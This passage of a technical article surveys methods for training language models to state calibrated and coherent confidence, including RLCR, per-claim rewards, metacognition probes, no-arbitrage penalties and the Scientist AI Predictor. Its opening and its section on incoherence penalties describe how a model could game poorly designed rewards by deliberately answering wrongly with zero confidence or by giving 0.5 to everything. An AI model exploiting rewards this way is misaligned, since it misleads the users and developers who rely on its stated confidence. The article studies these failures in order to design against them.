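Without the first term, a model could do best by cheating. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, the highest possible reward, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.24 on average. With the first term, an answer that has a probability *p* of being right earns *p* for correctness and, if its confidence is honest, loses $p(1-p)$ to the Brier score. Its reward is

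$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

on average, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other proper scoring rules would bring the cheating back. If we replace the Brier score with the logarithmic score, using natural logarithms, a surely wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns more than an honest answer with any chance of being right up to about 65%.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question, but left out one or both of the necessary ones in two thirds of cases. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. The table compares it with a model trained only for correctness, both alone and paired with a second model that learned to predict when its answers were right.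 The last three columns are averages over six other question sets, on subjects such as trivia, maths and science.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
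| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness has an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE equal to its error rate, as we would expect if it always stated 100% confidence. Its confidences would then imply 100 right answers in every 100, when it got 63. Given RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA, the number of right answers its confidences imply can be off by at most about 3 per 100. On the other question sets, that limit averages 21 per 100.

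RLCR had less of an advantage after training on maths problems. Its ECE on maths was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for correctness-only training, but the second model also reached 0.10.

Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from the reward, although writing an analysis of uncertainty helped too. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis, while the correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.34 even when told to write one.

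The researchers also tested coherence by sampling several answers to each question, averaging the model's confidence in each distinct answer, and checking whether the averages added up to at most 1. On HotpotQA, RLCR's totals were close to 1. On unfamiliar question sets, both trained models' totals exceeded 1, but RLCR's did so by much less.

RLCR's reward scores each answer separately, without comparing it to alternative answers, so the lower totals are a by-product of better calibration. They may also partly reflect how many different answers each model gave, since a model that repeats a single answer automatically passes the coherence check. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that RLCR models can still be highly confident in several contradictory answers.

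### Confidence in each claim of a long answer

A single confidence score for a whole biography doesn't show a reader which claims to check. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to divide its answer into separate claims and state its confidence in each. A fact-checking program looked for evidence and labelled each claim as correct or not.

One of their experiments applied RLCR's idea to every claim. If $z_k$ is 1 when claim *k* is correct and 0 otherwise, and $p_k$ is the model's confidence in it, the reward for an answer was

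$$r=\sum_k\left[z_k+1-(z_k-p_k)^2-\epsilon\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is a fixed charge per claim that discourages padding. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same prompt and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. On FactBench, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 83.9%. But about 95% of the confidences ended up above 0.9, and AUROC rose only from 0.605 to 0.620.

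Liu and Wang give two reasons. First, the sampled answers contain different claims, so their rewards differ mainly because of how many claims are correct. For example, replacing a wrong claim with a correct one, both at a confidence of 0.9, raises the reward by 1.8. Lowering a confidence from 0.9 to the correct value of 0.7 raises the expected reward by only 0.04. GRPO compares whole answers, so differences in correctness easily obscure this small improvement. Second, correct claims increasingly outnumbered wrong ones as training went on, so high confidence usually raised the reward. RLCR's short answers contain only one claim each, which may be why the same kind of reward worked better there.

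The final method trains confidence and correctness separately. In the confidence stage, a larger model edits the stated confidences without changing the claims, raising them for supported claims and lowering them for unsupported ones. DPO then trains the model to prefer the edited version. In the correctness stage, GRPO rewards correct claims but does not apply the reward to the tokens that express confidence.

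| Training, tested on FactBench | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Joint reward, right and wrong claims reweighted | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| Confidence stage only, with GRPO | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| Confidence stage only, with DPO | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
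| DPO, then correctness stage | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

Separating the stages was not enough to improve AUROC when GRPO trained confidence alone. AUROC improved with DPO, which compares two versions of an answer that make the same claims with different confidence.

DPO improved discrimination more than calibration. The joint reward with reweighting still had a slightly better Brier score than the final method. Liu and Wang put more weight on AUROC, because a model can do well on the other two measures by stating its average accuracy every time. All the Brier scores in the table are poor compared with that strategy, since a model with 84.4% accuracy that gave every claim a confidence of 0.844 would score about 0.13.

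On biographies, the full method raised accuracy from 45.7% to 65.9%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.189, compared with 0.124 for the original model's token probabilities. The editing step may partly explain the higher error, since it is not a proper scoring rule. It raises or lowers the confidence in a claim according to whether that one claim was correct, even if the confidence was already a well-calibrated 0.7.

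A reward that adds up separate scores also can't teach a model how its errors are related, because the expected reward is the same whether the errors are independent or always occur together.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

When training improves a model's confidence estimates, the model might have learned to recognise its mistakes, or it might have learned a shortcut that works only on familiar questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, using ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained each model to predict, before answering, the probability that it would choose the right option. They then tested the models on topics that were not in the training data.

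The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. Part of the difference may come from how confidence was measured, because the first figure used the models' stated confidence and the second used predictions from a probe on the model's internal activations.

The researchers then compared the predictions with the accuracy and consistency of the model's answers. They measured accuracy as the probability the model gave to the right option. Consistency is 1 if the model always chooses the same option and 0 if it spreads its choices evenly. A model that always picks the same wrong option has an accuracy of 0 and a consistency of 1.

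On medical questions, the predictions of a trained Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They never fell below 25%, the chance level with four options, even on the many questions the model almost always got wrong. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions were to the training data. The arithmetic topics resembled one another, while a medical topic such as ophthalmology can be unlike the rest. When they tested arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions followed consistency there too. Across all the tests, predictions for questions further from the training data tended to be closer to consistency than to accuracy, with a moderate correlation of 0.49. The subjects also differ in other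 ways, so distance from the training data may not be the cause. But the explanation fits what happened during training, when the models learned to follow consistency early and accuracy later, and learned the latter only on questions like those they had trained on.

The shortcut can produce wrong totals in a new subject. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time it is asked certain familiar questions, and 80% of those answers are right, so it learns to give such answers a confidence of 0.8. If only half of its equally consistent answers are right in an unfamiliar subject, its confidences will imply 80 right answers in 100 when there are 50. A proper-score reward can't prevent this if the model can't distinguish the familiar errors from the unfamiliar ones, because 0.8 was the best confidence to report on the training questions.

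### Penalties for incoherence and their trivial solutions

A developer can also penalize contradictions directly. For a claim and its negation, a simple penalty is

$$\big(q(A)+q(\text{not }A)-1\big)^2$$

A coherence penalty needs no answer key, so it can cover claims that nobody has checked. But a model can avoid the penalty completely by giving 0.5 to every claim and its negation. The table compares this solution with three other pairs of confidences.

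| Confidence in A and in not A | Penalty | Squared error if A is true | Squared error if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 1.62 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The first three pairs get the same penalty, although one is uninformative about A and the other two give conflicting probabilities for it. The last pair gets the largest penalty, but if A has a 70% chance of being true, its expected squared error is 0.44, lower than the uninformative pair's 0.50. Training on the penalty alone could therefore replace useful confidence values with uninformative ones.

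A calibration test that pools claims and negations would miss the problem as well, because exactly half of them are true.

Training therefore needs a second term that depends on whether claims are true, such as the Brier score on claims with known answers. If A has a 70% chance of being true, the expected squared error is minimized only by a confidence of 0.7 in A and 0.3 in not-A, which also incurs no coherence penalty.

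LoCo-LMs (2024), an early method of this kind, used a loss tied to a fixed set of facts and rules, according to Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026). Dragonevskiy's method penalizes a model by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against it, so the penalty can cover any contradiction that a bettor can find.

Dragonevskiy also proves that ordinary next-token training can cause a model to contradict itself. Suppose one author asserts a claim, another denies it, and each writes half of the training text. If the first author wrote 80% of the text in one style and the second wrote 80% of the text in another, the best possible predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in the first style and 0.2 in the second. A bettor can buy the claim at 0.2 and sell it at 0.8, for a profit of 0.6 whether or not it is true. More data would not help, because both probabilities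 are correct predictions of the text. They are a problem only for a user who asks the same question in both styles and expects the same answer.

The experiments used two kinds of bet, one on a claim and its negation and one on the same claim in two question formats, Russian yes/no and English true/false. With one contract split between the two sides, the guaranteed profits are

$$\frac{|q(A)+q(\text{not }A)-1|}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|q_1(A)-q_2(A)|}{2}$$

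where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the confidences in the two formats. The full training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,(\text{profit})+\mu\,(q-t)^2$$

The first term trains the model to answer factual questions correctly. The last term is the Brier score on the claims in the bets whose truth value *t* is known. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on material not in the training data. Chain questions require combining several comparisons.

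| Training | Profit on negations (median) | Profit between formats (mean) | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on chain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% | 73% |
| Task only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Task and penalty | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Task and truth term | 0.118 | 0.137 | – | – |
| All three | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

A profit of 0.237 means that the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.47. The penalty almost eliminated this error, but without the truth term, two of the four runs collapsed. Some of the collapsed models gave 0.5 to everything, and others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent but had little to do with the truth. The task term already rewarded correct answers to some factual questions, but this did not reliably prevent collapse on the claims in the bets.

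With all three terms, eight of ten runs passed Dragonevskiy's stability test, and another narrowly missed. The truth term is a plausible reason, but the experiment also kept the best of several training checkpoints for each model, so it does not isolate the truth term's effect.

The penalty's contribution to coherence is clearer. The truth term alone more than halved the profit on negations compared with task-only training, but only the penalty reduced the profit between formats.

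The effects carried over to some contradictions that the training had not covered. Violations of transitivity fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, whereas task-only training raised them to 0.020. In a second model family, the penalty also reduced the median profit on a new wording of negation from 0.126 to 0.005. In another test, a small network that had to find the profitable bets itself learned to place 75% of its stakes on real contradictions instead of decoys.

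Training was less reliable on a larger model with 7 billion parameters. With the same settings, one of four runs ended with 51% accuracy on facts. Four later runs with adjusted settings avoided this. Before training, the larger model had looked coherent on many rules partly because it was nearly certain of most answers, the same saturation that affected C1.

These results show that a penalty can reduce contradictions without lowering accuracy, at least in small models on sentences built from templates. The table's last two columns measure whether answers are right, not whether confidence matches accuracy, so the results don't show that the resulting probabilities are calibrated. Dragonevskiy also notes that the method does not directly address factual errors. A model can assign high probability to the claim that the Earth is flat and still be coherent, in which case a bettor has no guaranteed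 profit against it.

### The Scientist AI objective

The Scientist AI, a design from the nonprofit LawZero, would train a model towards a single probability distribution instead of penalizing contradictions one by one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a neural network that approximates the Bayesian posterior predictive, which averages the predictions of all possible theories, weighting each theory by its probability given the data.

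Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out formal requirements for this network, which they call the Predictor. If $P_n$ is the posterior after *n* observations and *Q* is the Predictor's set of answers, the training objective *J* must satisfy

$$J(P_n)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(Q)>0\ \text{ for every } Q\ne P_n$$

This rules out giving 0.5 to every question, unless 0.5 is the correct posterior probability for each. A Predictor that reached the posterior would be coherent on every question, because all its answers would come from one distribution. It might still be miscalibrated, because poor data or poor initial assumptions can make the posterior wrong. Dawid's coherent forecaster has the same limitation.

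The design also handles authors who contradict each other. The training data would record that an author wrote a claim, and the Predictor would treat the claim's truth as a separate, unobserved fact. Two authors can then disagree without giving the Predictor a reason to assign the claim two different probabilities.

The Predictor could answer a question directly or average its answers over explanations that another trained component proposes. At the optimum, the two results agree by the law of total probability, which Potash used to test models without this training.

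Bengio and colleagues prove that unjustified near-certainty becomes rare as training continues. In one version of the result, the Predictor fails on a question if it assigns a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or makes the corresponding error near zero. The proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on almost all the questions users ask. Each failure requires the two to differ by more than 0.05, so the conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption.

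The proof does not address whether real training would converge. Exact Bayesian inference is usually intractable, and Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor will never represent a perfectly consistent distribution in practice. Their full design would not start from an existing language model, but they suggest fine-tuning one with the Scientist AI objective could provide evidence about how well the approach works.
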